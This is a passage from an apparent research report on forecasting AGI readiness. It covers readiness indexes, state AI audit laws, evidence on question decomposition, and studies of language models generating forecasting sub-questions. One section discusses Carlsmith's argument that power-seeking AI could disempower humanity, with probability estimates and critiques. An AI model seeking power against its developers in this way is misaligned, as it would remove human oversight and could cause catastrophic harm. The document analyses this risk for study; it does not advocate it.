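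The other option is to tie the questions to the arrival of AGI, as Metaculus does in its questions about the world five years after AGI. One readiness question could be whether the US government was keeping a public incident list on the day before the first general AI system became public. That would measure preparation at the right moment. But nobody would know in advance when the question would resolve, so the index would no longer give a government a date to plan for.

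### The components and recent law

Legislation on transparency and audits has advanced further than any other item on the workshop's list, mainly through the states. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, which requires leading AI labs to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to have independent auditors check their compliance every year. The law defines those risks as incidents in which a model contributes materially to mass casualties or property damage by helping with weapons, carrying out autonomous attacks or escaping its developer's control, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

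This closely matches one of the two ideas that tied for first place, and it came three and a half years before 2030. If only a federal law counts, the component is still open. If a state law counts, it could resolve "yes" but provide little evidence about readiness, because the auditors check each company against its own standards, and a lab with a weak framework could pass every audit.

The table shows how forecasts for some components and related questions have changed.

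| Question | Good answer | Autumn 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the US government maintain a public list of AI safety incidents on 1 January 2030? | Yes | 58.5% | – |
| Will any frontier model come out in 2029 without a third-party evaluation? | No | 60% | 75% |
| Will every frontier lab be collaborating with another on safety on 1 January 2030? | Yes | – | 11% |
| Will the US government mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029? | Yes | 25% | 34% |
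| What share of alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment techniques sufficient? | High | 40.6% | 19.8% |

With equal weights, the first three questions alone would score about −37. This illustrates how the formula treats real forecasts, but the other components and the workshop's weights could easily change the result.

Forecasters became more hopeful about federal safety checks and less hopeful about outside evaluations. These trends are compatible, because a government can require checks without requiring that outsiders do them. Also, a single release without an outside evaluation is enough for a "yes" on the evaluation question. If companies released ten frontier models in 2029 and each had an independent 13% chance of skipping an outside evaluation, the chance that at least one would skip it would be about 75%. The forecast is therefore compatible with most models getting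 an evaluation. Similarly, one lab's refusal to cooperate would be enough for a "no" on the collaboration question. It may be right to judge by the least careful developer, but the answers would hardly change if all the others improved.

The Illinois law came after the June forecasts, and it's unclear how much it should change them. An audit of a company's framework doesn't test whether a particular model has dangerous capabilities. If the framework doesn't call for outside testing, the company could follow it perfectly and still release a model that no outsider has evaluated.

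Incident reporting has moved less clearly. Some state laws require companies to report certain AI incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI found it uncertain whether they would cover one real case that caused limited financial harm and no injuries. Companies may have to report an incident only if it meets several disputed conditions, such as involving deception or pointing to a greater risk to the public. The institute objects that often nobody can tell whether an incident meets these conditions without the information the reports are supposed to provide.

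A reporting duty also doesn't create a public list. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal for a federal database, which is closer to what the component requires. A supporter from the Future Society, a think tank, argued that taking part would help companies in court by letting them show they had learned from reported incidents. Another person in the article thought one form of the policy would face "stiff odds". The 58.5% forecast from 2025 looks reasonable for a list of any kind by 2030, but a list based on narrow reporting rules could leave out most of the incidents that would show whether the world was ready.

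The biggest swing was in the question about alignment experts, and it seems to have had little to do with legislation. Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025) had a median of 23.6% from 14 forecasters in January 2025, 40.6% by September, and 19.8% from 37 forecasters in June 2026. These figures are shares of experts, so the formula for yes-or-no questions doesn't strictly apply. If an index treated them as probabilities and gave the question an eighth of the total weight, the fall from 40.6% to 19.8% would lower the score by about five points. With so few forecasters, much of that fall could come from who happened to answer.

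OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that includes third-party audits and comparable transparency reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the framework for listing obligations that are really a sequence, in which the most important requirements depend on others that the framework doesn't mention. For example, auditors can't do much until someone decides what they should test and what counts as a pass. A weighted sum can't represent this order. If Congress required audits in 2027 but nobody agreed on a test until 2032, the index in 2030 would still give full credit for the law.

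## When splitting a question helps and when it distorts

People who build indexes and issue trees assume that forecasters predict the parts of a large question better than the whole. Researchers have tested that assumption since the 1970s, mostly on quantities found in an almanac. They found that splitting a question made answers much more accurate in some cases and much less accurate in others.

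### Guessing a number in parts

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students up to five questions, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States had produced in 1969. About half the students guessed directly. The others answered smaller questions, including what percentage of Americans smoked cigarettes and how many cigarettes a pound of tobacco makes, and the researchers calculated an answer from their responses. The researchers measured error as a ratio, so if the true value was 10, guesses of 2 and 50 were both off by a factor of 5.

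Three groups of students provided 13 comparisons between guessing an answer directly and splitting the question first. Splitting was significantly more accurate in nine and slightly less accurate in one. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct guesses were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones. Splitting generally helped most on the harder questions. In one group, it made no difference to guesses about the number of American families, where the median error was already a factor of only 1.3. For the number of postcards that students had sent to a radio contest, it cut the median error from a factor of 831 to a factor of 148, which is still too large for the guesses to be useful.

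The researchers had written the smaller questions. In a side test, 11 students who split two of the problems themselves did worse than 11 who were given a ready-made split. The difference wasn't significant, but it suggests that the choice of smaller questions may matter.

An estimate built from rough guesses like these is often called a Fermi estimate, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. Another of the five questions was how many students had dropped out of American high schools in 1969. Its parts were the population, the share of people at school, the share of those in high school, and the share of those who dropped out. Suppose the true figures were 200 million, 30%, 25% and 18%, which give 2.7 million, close to the almanac's answer. A student who guesses 250 million, 24%, 30% and 15% has got every part wrong by between 17% and 25%. But two guesses are too high and two too low, and

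$$250 \text{ million} \times 0.24 \times 0.30 \times 0.15 = 2.7 \text{ million}.$$

Errors don't cancel when they have a common cause. Suppose an official wants to know how many testers a government needs to check new AI models. The true figures are 40 models a year, 10 tests per model and 200 hours per test, which makes 80,000 hours, or 50 testers working 1,600 hours a year. The official overestimates how fast the industry is moving and guesses 60 models, 15 tests and 300 hours. Each guess is 50% too high, so the estimate is 169 testers, more than three times the right number.

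Random errors also grow when people multiply estimates, but more slowly. If each of four parts is typically off by a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by about $1.5^{\sqrt{4}}$, or 2.25. If all four always err in the same direction, it is off by $1.5^4$, or about 5. These errors are acceptable if a direct guess would have been worse. In the first group of students, the median direct guess for the number of dropouts was off by a factor of 5.3, so splitting the question would be worthwhile. Splitting would be a mistake for a quantity that people can guess directly to within 20%.

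### Where splitting made things worse

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested whether splitting a question helps, using 280 people and ten quantities. They expected it to help only when the quantity was very large and very uncertain, because most people have little feel for huge numbers. For example, the 1975 article misprinted the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and later papers repeated the figure without anyone questioning it.

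The table gives the typical factor by which people were wrong.

| Quantity | True value | Direct guess | Split guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
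| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting helped with five of the six large quantities, although the gains for shoes and trousers could easily be due to chance. MacGregor and Armstrong report an overall gain of roughly 20-fold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them instead gives a typical improvement of about fourfold.

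The question about Argentine immigrants shows how splitting can backfire. The answer is fairly small, but one of the parts was the population of the United States, which the median participant got wrong by a factor of almost two. People were no surer of the parts than of the total, and their errors compounded. Splitting a question is therefore justified only when people are uncertain about the whole and can estimate the parts more accurately.

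Splitting didn't make people much better at judging their own accuracy either. Those who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but 11% were. For those who guessed in parts, the figures were 33% and 9%.

### Splitting a probability

The trees and conditional forecasts in earlier sections combine probabilities, which behave differently from quantities. No probability can exceed 100%, and combining conditional forecasts involves averaging as well as multiplying.

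In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) derived a formula for the random error in a probability built from smaller estimates, and compared that error with the error of a direct estimate. Random error is what makes a person answer 55% one day and 65% the next without learning anything new.

A simplified version for one sub-question shows when splitting reduces this error. Write $p$ for $P(c)$, $a$ for $P(U|c)$ and $b$ for $P(U|\text{not }c)$. If each of the three estimates has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the combined forecast is roughly

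$$\sigma^2\left[p^2 + (1-p)^2 + (a-b)^2\right].$$

In the earlier example of the competitor's launch, $p$ was 25%, $a$ was 30% and $b$ was 70%. If $\sigma$ is 10 percentage points for every estimate, the combined forecast has an error of about 9 points, slightly better than the direct estimate's 10. If $c$ instead has a 20% chance, and $U$ has a 90% chance with $c$ and a 10% chance without it, the combined forecast's error rises to about 11.5 points, which is worse than estimating $U$ directly.

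Splitting works in the first case because it averages two noisy forecasts. In the second, the answer depends so heavily on $c$ that almost all of any error in $c$ carries over into the result. A large gap between $a$ and $b$ makes a sub-question informative, but it also makes the result more sensitive to errors in $c$, so sub-questions chosen for their high value of information need the most careful forecasts.

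The experimental evidence is encouraging but limited. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions both directly and by way of a related event. The researchers repeated the questionnaire to measure consistency, and they scored accuracy with a quadratic rule from the same family as the Brier score. Answers reached by way of the related event were more consistent and more accurate.

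However, consistency does not protect against a shared or repeated mistake, because a forecaster who overlooks the same danger every time will still give consistent answers.

### Branches that nobody misses

Engineers draw fault trees to show everything that could make a system fail. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people different versions of a tree for a car that won't start, some of which left out whole categories of causes. Students and mechanics who saw these incomplete trees should have assigned much more probability to causes not on the tree, but both groups barely noticed that anything was missing.

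An official looking at the British readiness tree might similarly feel that its four branches cover nearly everything, even though none covers an AGI that a foreign company puts online. Adding an "other" branch would help only if people gave it enough weight, and doctors in a similar test didn't. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest saw a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions.

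Doctors given the short list assigned "none of the above" a probability of 50% on average. Doctors given the long list assigned a total of 69% to the three extra conditions and "none of the above", which together covered the same possibilities. The probability assigned to gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one. All the doctors knew their answers had to add up to 100%, so that rule doesn't prevent this distortion.

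Both the content and the number of branches on a tree can affect people's judgments. In the fault-tree study, participants judged a cause more important when the researchers split it into two branches. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, attribute this kind of effect to a bias towards giving every listed possibility an equal chance. Someone who knows nothing about four branches might start by giving each 25%. If one branch is then split in two, the starting point becomes 20% for each of the five, which gives the split branch 40% in total. The same bias could affect the weights of an index. Workshop participants who give points to individual questions might give oversight more weight just because two questions cover it instead of one.

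### Parts that add up to more than the whole

Tversky and Koehler developed a general account of these effects in *Support Theory* (1994). People, they argued, attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description $A$ has a certain amount of support, $s(A)$, which depends on the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of $A$ against an alternative $B$ is

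$$P(A,B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}.$$

Listing the cases within a description usually brings more evidence to mind, which raises its support. Suppose "a serious AI incident next year" has a support of 2 and "no serious incident" has a support of 3. The judged chance of an incident is then 2/(2+3), or 40%. If the question instead lists a failure of the power grid, a mass fraud, an attack on a hospital and any other serious incident, each of the four might have a support of 1, for a total of 4. The judged chance then rises to 4/(4+3), or 57%, even though the question still covers the same events.

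Redelmeier and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when 52 expert physicians read about a heart attack patient and each judged the probability of one of four possible outcomes. The average probabilities were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, but the averages add up to 164%. When medical students judged only whether the patient would survive the hospital stay or die during it, the two averages added up to 99%. People apparently give consistent probabilities for two opposite outcomes, but overestimate the probability of any specific outcome when the alternatives are left vague.

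The effect can also change what people do. When a case description mentioned several possible diagnoses, 32% of medical students recommended a brain scan, compared with 20% when it named only sinusitis.

A longer description can still be better than a shorter one. The long list probably improved the first group's answers by reminding them of appendicitis. But the heart attack physicians overestimated every outcome compared with published frequencies, so reading more detail into the question did not help them. Redelmeier and colleagues advise comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. A readiness tree with a long list of ways to fail therefore needs an equally specific list of ways people might prevent or contain each failure.

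### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Support theory is about lists in which any one item is enough. When every item has to be true, splitting tends to push the estimated probability down instead. The best-known example in AI forecasting is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), written while he worked at the funder Open Philanthropy. He broke one route to catastrophe before 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. These are the figures from the report's first version, in 2021.

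| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power against their makers' wishes are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
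| The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Moderate changes of view could produce that increase, since adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises the product from 5% to 12%.

The number of premises is partly a choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) covers much of the same argument as Carlsmith, with slightly different claims. It lists AI systems' awareness of what they are, and of whether they are in training, as a separate claim, while Carlsmith included a similar kind of awareness in the first premise.

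### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, warned against multiplying long chains of this kind. The main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages Silver said Trump had to pass. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, and $0.5^6$ is 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 75%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

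Yudkowsky finds three mistakes in such chains. One is that people may forget to make each stage's probability conditional on the earlier stages having happened. A candidate who has won the early primaries has shown that voters like him, so his chance at each later stage is better than even. In a passage that Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Yudkowsky adds that even people who know this may update too little, because imagining a surprise affects us less than seeing one happen.

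Carlsmith did use conditional probabilities, so only the weaker form of this objection could apply. For the fifth premise, he gave a 40% chance that humanity would permanently lose control, given that AI systems had already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage. In that world, the usual safeguards would have failed at least once, which should raise the estimate, but governments would also be alarmed and might finally act, which should lower it. Someone who merely imagines the damage may not think through either consequence.

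The second mistake is to treat one route to an outcome as the only one. Carlsmith's third premise is that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones. Even if that were false, a careless company might still release a dangerous one. Carlsmith accepts that the conclusion could be true even if some premises are false, and therefore calls the product of their probabilities, 5%, a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. Carlsmith also warns against taking that figure as the total risk.

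The third is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. They may say 80% when they ought to say 90%. The error is small for a single premise, but multiplying six such premises gives about 26% instead of 53%.

| Probability of each premise | One premise | Three premises | Six premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 74% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 85% | 85% | 61% | 38% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 26% |

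Someone who should have assigned 90% to each of six premises but assigned 80% would report 26% instead of 53%, and would think a catastrophe unlikely when it is more likely than not. More premises compound the error. Carlsmith also mentions this danger and tried to check the separate numbers against an overall sense of the risk.

### Is it a fallacy?

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid for any number of events. For three, $P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C)$ equals $P(A) \times P(B|A) \times P(C|A \text{ and } B)$. A critic who thinks the product is too low has to identify a wrong factor or a missing route to the outcome, because having many factors doesn't by itself make the product wrong.

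Silver's forecast is also weaker evidence against chains than it looks. If the first four stages really were coin tosses and Trump, having passed them, had a 75% chance of passing both of the last two, the forecast should have been $0.5^4 \times 0.75$, or 4.7%, instead of 1.6%. Silver's figure would have been too low by a factor of three, but Trump's victory would still have been a surprise. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance, and the likelier mistake was in the last two stages.

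Splitting a question can also make the overall estimate too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that the probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives add, and so do any overestimates. If a disaster could happen in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a true chance of 1%, someone who gives each one 3% because it feels more natural will report a total of 30% instead of 10%. Support theory predicts this kind of error, since describing each route makes it seem more likely.

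Whoever chooses the split can therefore influence the answer. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares objected that survival requires many things to go right, so the chain of steps should lead to survival rather than catastrophe. If survival depended on five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of survival would be 33% and the chance of catastrophe 67%. If catastrophe depended on five such steps, its chance would be 33%. Soares used only three steps, giving an 85% chance that the technology arrives in time and 95% for each of the other two, and put the risk by 2070 at more than 77%.

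Most of the gap between 5% and 77% still comes from a disagreement about AI. If the technology arrives, Carlsmith's other numbers imply an 8% chance of catastrophe, and Soares's imply 90%. Regrouping the questions would not reconcile these estimates. But asking each of them to forecast using the other's chain of questions would show how much their own framing had affected their numbers, and whether each could defend the same estimate with both chains.

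### From almanacs to AGI

MacGregor and Armstrong recommend checking that a question is suitable before splitting it. The forecaster first asks people how unsure they are of the total, then gives a small group both the direct question and the split version and compares how much the answers to each vary. If the direct answers vary less, the forecaster should use those. Only the question about wheat met all their conditions, and splitting it reduced the error from a factor of 46 to a factor of 7. It also helps to look up any part that somebody has already measured, such as the population of the United States, instead of estimating it.

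Splitting has also helped with some real forecasts. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum separated influences that push a statistic in different directions, as growing traffic and safer cars do for road deaths. Forecast errors fell by more than half for nine series that wholly or partly met their conditions for splitting, and hardly changed for three that didn't. In *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change*, Tessier and Armstrong (2015) reported that earlier research had found an average error reduction of 35%. These studies are closer to forecasting than almanac questions are, but they rely on statistics that go back years, and nobody has such a series for AGI readiness.

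AGI readiness easily meets the first condition, because people are very unsure about it. It's much less clear that they can judge the parts better. A forecaster can probably say more about whether Parliament will pass a particular law than about readiness in general. But judging whether technical safeguards would hold against a system that doesn't exist yet may be as hard as judging readiness as a whole. Errors across the parts are also unlikely to be independent, because someone who is too optimistic about AI companies will tend to be too optimistic about safeguards, outside testing and incident reports.

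Another advantage of the almanac questions was that their parts gave the answer by definition. The number of dropouts, for example, is the population multiplied by the share of people in high school and the share of those who dropped out. No such formula turns a regulator's powers and the result of an emergency exercise into readiness, so a team could forecast every end point of the British tree perfectly and still go wrong when it combined them.

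Researchers could test questions of intermediate difficulty, such as whether a named panel will judge a country's response to the next large cyber-attack adequate. They could randomly assign forecasters to answer directly, use one tree of sub-questions, or use a second tree written by someone else, and then score the forecasts after the panel rules. Even before then, a large difference between the forecasts from the two trees would be a warning sign that the choice of sub-questions was affecting the answer.

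## Writing sub-questions with language models

Writing good forecasting questions takes a lot of work, as the drafts of the emergency exercise question showed. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that an expert forecaster also needed an average of 13 minutes to decide the answer to each question, even with AI assistance. At that rate, 1,500 questions would take 325 hours.

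Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do much of this work. To help with a question like AGI readiness, a model would have to write sub-questions that people can resolve, find ones whose answers would change people's forecasts, and cover the whole issue. There is good evidence that models can write clear questions, but much less that they can find informative ones. Hardly anyone has tested whether they can cover the whole of a vague issue.

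### From news articles to 1,499 questions

Earlier automated systems mostly wrote questions from regularly published figures, such as share prices and weather records, which produce questions that are either trivial or closely related to one another. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model instead reads a news article and writes a question that the article already answers. Such questions are useful for training and testing forecasters who haven't seen the article, but not for planning.

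Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch built a system that generates questions about future events. It starts from a "seed", a piece of text that suggests a subject, because models prompted for ideas without one tend to repeat themselves or produce topics that are too broad. The seeds were 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies.

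For each seed, a research agent (a language model that can search the web and read pages) proposed up to seven rough questions. In earlier trials, models without these abilities cited sources that didn't exist and wrote questions about events that were no longer possible, such as whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025 when its organisers had already moved it to 2026.

A second agent turned each rough question into a full one with resolution criteria. The researchers advised it to replace vague events with measurable signs of them. For example, instead of asking whether China and Taiwan will go to war, it could ask whether either will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. That question is much clearer, but it could resolve "yes" after a brief clash and "no" after a long blockade.

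They also told the agent to choose thresholds that made the answer as uncertain as possible. This makes sense for a tournament, because forecasters can't show much skill on a question with an obvious answer. It works less well for measuring readiness. If the AI Security Institute were likely to have about 250 staff in 2028, the agent would write a question about whether it will have more than 250, even if the institute needed 400 to do its job.

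Three more agents checked whether research would improve a forecast on each question, whether its wording was ambiguous, and whether an agent could find the answer. Only questions with the top rating on all three checks passed. After the researchers removed duplicates, 1,499 of the 14,073 full questions remained, or about 11%. The system's quality figures therefore describe only these filtered questions, not a model's first drafts.

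### How good were they?

The questions were due between 15 October and 31 December 2025. In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. Their answers differed on 131 questions, which went to a fourth agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

An expert forecaster then checked 100 questions by hand. Three of them should have been annulled because the necessary data didn't exist, and the agents had resolved four incorrectly. After a small adjustment for sample size, the headline estimates are that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous and that the agents resolved about 95% correctly. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, while an estimated 4% should have been annulled here. But the 95% interval for the 4% estimate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the system may be no better than Metaculus on this measure.

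Other expert forecasters who rated 149 of the questions were more critical. They rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and considered another 17% trivial or uninteresting.

Questions about obscure events caused particular trouble, because an agent may find nothing in a search and conclude that nothing happened. The Gemini agents made this mistake on a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. Many readiness questions are similarly obscure, such as whether a department has published a report on an exercise. Bosse and colleagues also noticed that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve "no", so a tree full of them would mostly measure how slowly governments act.

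The researchers then had several models forecast the questions. If the questions reward skill, stronger models should get lower Brier scores, and they did.

| Model that made the forecast | Model that did the research | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 |

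About 29% of the questions resolved "yes", so someone who answered 29% every time would have scored 0.21.

### Did sub-questions improve the forecasts?

Bosse and colleagues also tested decomposition on 500 of the questions, chosen at random. For each one, an agent wrote three to five sub-questions. The sub-questions had to differ from one another, have uncertain answers, and make sense to a forecaster who didn't know the main question. GPT-5 researched and forecast each sub-question. Gemini 3 Pro then forecast the main question using the original research and GPT-5's new research and forecasts. It weighed the sub-question forecasts itself rather than combining them with a formula.

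Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score was 0.141 (95% interval 0.122 to 0.161) without the sub-questions and 0.132 (0.115 to 0.149) with them. The improvement of 0.009 is more than half the difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on the full set, so it would be valuable if it is real. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the 500 questions, the version with sub-questions did better 94.4% of the time. They call the improvement significant, but it just misses the usual 5% threshold even on a one-sided test.

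The gain came entirely from calibration. The calibration part of the score, where lower is better, fell from 0.026 to 0.008. The discrimination part, where higher is better, fell from 0.091 to 0.083. The sub-questions made the probabilities more realistic but didn't help the model tell which events would happen. On the full set, the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, well above the 29% of questions that resolved "yes". If the sub-questions mainly corrected this bias, lowering every forecast a little might have worked about as well.

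The experiment also can't separate the effect of splitting a question from the effect of doing more research. The agents ran additional searches for each sub-question, two days after the original searches. A better comparison would have the model do the same amount of extra research on the undivided question.

Other systems split a question without writing resolvable sub-questions. In *ForecastCompass* (2026), a model lists up to five factors, along with the usual effect of each and a mistake to avoid. This may be enough to improve a forecast, but other people can't forecast or score the factors separately.

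Even if the gain is real, it applies to precise questions due to resolve within about ten weeks, and may not carry over to a question as vague and distant as AGI readiness.

### Which answers moved the market

A sub-question can be clear and still give us almost no information about the larger issue. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measures how informative models' sub-questions are, using 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Eight models each read up to ten news articles about a market question and wrote one sub-question that would resolve within a set period of up to 30 days. Another model later found each sub-question's answer and when it became known.

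The researchers compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before that time with its average in the 24 hours after, using the same divergence that defines VOI. In the earlier studies, people predicted how much an answer would change their minds, whereas this study measured how much the market's forecast actually changed. As with Metaculus' conditional pairs, only one of each question's possible answers occurs, so the researchers averaged over many questions to get an estimate for each model.

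| Sub-question writer or comparison | Information (bits) | Average price change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 1.9 |
| A random moment | 0.007 | 1.9 |
| The best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | 13.1 |

Only the top three models did significantly better than a random moment, and Dai and colleagues didn't correct those tests for multiple comparisons. No model could be expected to match the best moment, because large price changes often follow events nobody foresaw.

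The clarity of a model's questions was almost unrelated to how informative they were. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest OpenAI model tested, wrote resolvable questions 94% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-5.4, but its questions were the least informative of all. A team that checked only whether its questions could be resolved might conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo was good enough.

Small differences in wording also affected the scores. After the jewel theft at the Louvre in October 2025, traders on one market bet on whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a sub-question about whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote one about whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. When the police arrested two people, the market's probability rose from about 24% to 43%, so Claude's question scored 0.135 bits.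 The charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, so DeepSeek's question scored only 0.002 bits.

This example also shows a weakness of the measure, which counts only what happens around the moment of resolution. A sub-question may be very informative but get a low score if its answer becomes obvious over several weeks. About 64% of the sub-questions resolved "no" because nothing had happened by the deadline, and traders had often expected that. Unrelated news can also move prices.

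Dai and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they gave three other models the answers to the sub-questions and asked them to forecast the market questions. Answers to Claude Opus 4.6's sub-questions improved the average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176. This is a larger gain than in the FutureSearch experiment, but here the forecasters knew the answers to the sub-questions, while FutureSearch's had only forecasts of them.

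Better models wrote more informative questions, with a correlation of 0.90 between their scores and a general index of AI capability. Newer models may well do better, but the study had to leave them out because it used past events whose outcomes they might have learned in training.

### Eight models, one idea

Asking several models instead of one doesn't necessarily produce a wider range of questions. In the Louvre example, five of the eight questions were essentially about the arrest of a suspect. Across all 293 markets, the average similarity between two models' sub-questions was about 0.75 on a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning.

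Even so, when two very similar sub-questions both included a numerical threshold, the thresholds differed 84% of the time. Using several models could therefore help a team compare wordings of an idea it already has, but seems less likely to produce an idea it has overlooked.

Models may also repeat questions that are already popular on forecasting platforms, since their training data probably includes many of them. That would be a serious weakness, because the expert interviews were most useful for finding subjects that the platforms had missed. The similarity figures don't prove that models copy platforms, because Dai and colleagues gave every model the same news articles, which would push the models towards the same questions anyway. Researchers could test for copying more directly by counting how many of a model's sub-questions are not already on Metaculus or Manifold.

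Starting from the news has a similar effect. Many of FutureSearch's questions were about regulation, Gaza, court cases and hurricanes, and the researchers acknowledge that their method favours current affairs over science and technology. If no journalist has noticed that a country lacks a plan for shutting down a dangerous AI system, no article will prompt a question about it. Short deadlines narrow the range further. The system in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) writes batches of about 50 questions due within 24 hours, aimed at a forecasting model's weaknesses. Such questions can't cover much of what would make a country ready in 2030, though they may be excellent practice for the model.

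### What a model's own forecasts disagree about

One way to look for missing sub-questions is to have a model forecast the same event many times and see where its reasons differ. Reber, Reber and colleagues did this for 59 college basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026). They also asked models to predict where the reasons would differ without seeing the forecasts.

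The researchers pooled the predicted and actual points of disagreement and grouped those with the same meaning. For the basketball games, 13.4% of the groups contained both predicted and actual points, compared with 39.2% expected if the two labels were shuffled at random. For the Metaculus questions, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. The model was therefore poor at predicting what its own forecasts would depend on.

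Every point of disagreement counted equally, so these figures don't show how many important ones the model missed. The researchers also used small models. For the Metaculus questions, the model making the predictions saw only the question's text, while the forecasts drew on web searches.

Many of the actual disagreements also make poor forecasting questions. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that its forecasts would differ on whether free throws would be decisive. One actual disagreement was over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Anyone could look that up, so the right response is to correct the mistaken forecasts rather than ask forecasters about it.

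Still, a team could try this on AGI readiness before drawing a tree. If half of the forecasts were based on a foreign company's AI reaching Britain and half left out that possibility, comparing them would reveal the branch missing from the British tree. The team would miss it if every forecast left it out, because the forecasts wouldn't differ on that point.

Metaculus has also used its AI, in a program called Radiant, to generate an entire forecasting map of the kind used in integrated strategic forecasting. The map covers how the AI landscape will change now that AI agents have shipped as desktop products. This could save a team a lot of drafting, but Metaculus doesn't seem to have published a test of whether such maps leave out important drivers, or whether their questions are more informative than ones people write. A map that looks complete could also make gaps harder to notice, as the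 fault trees did for mechanics.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

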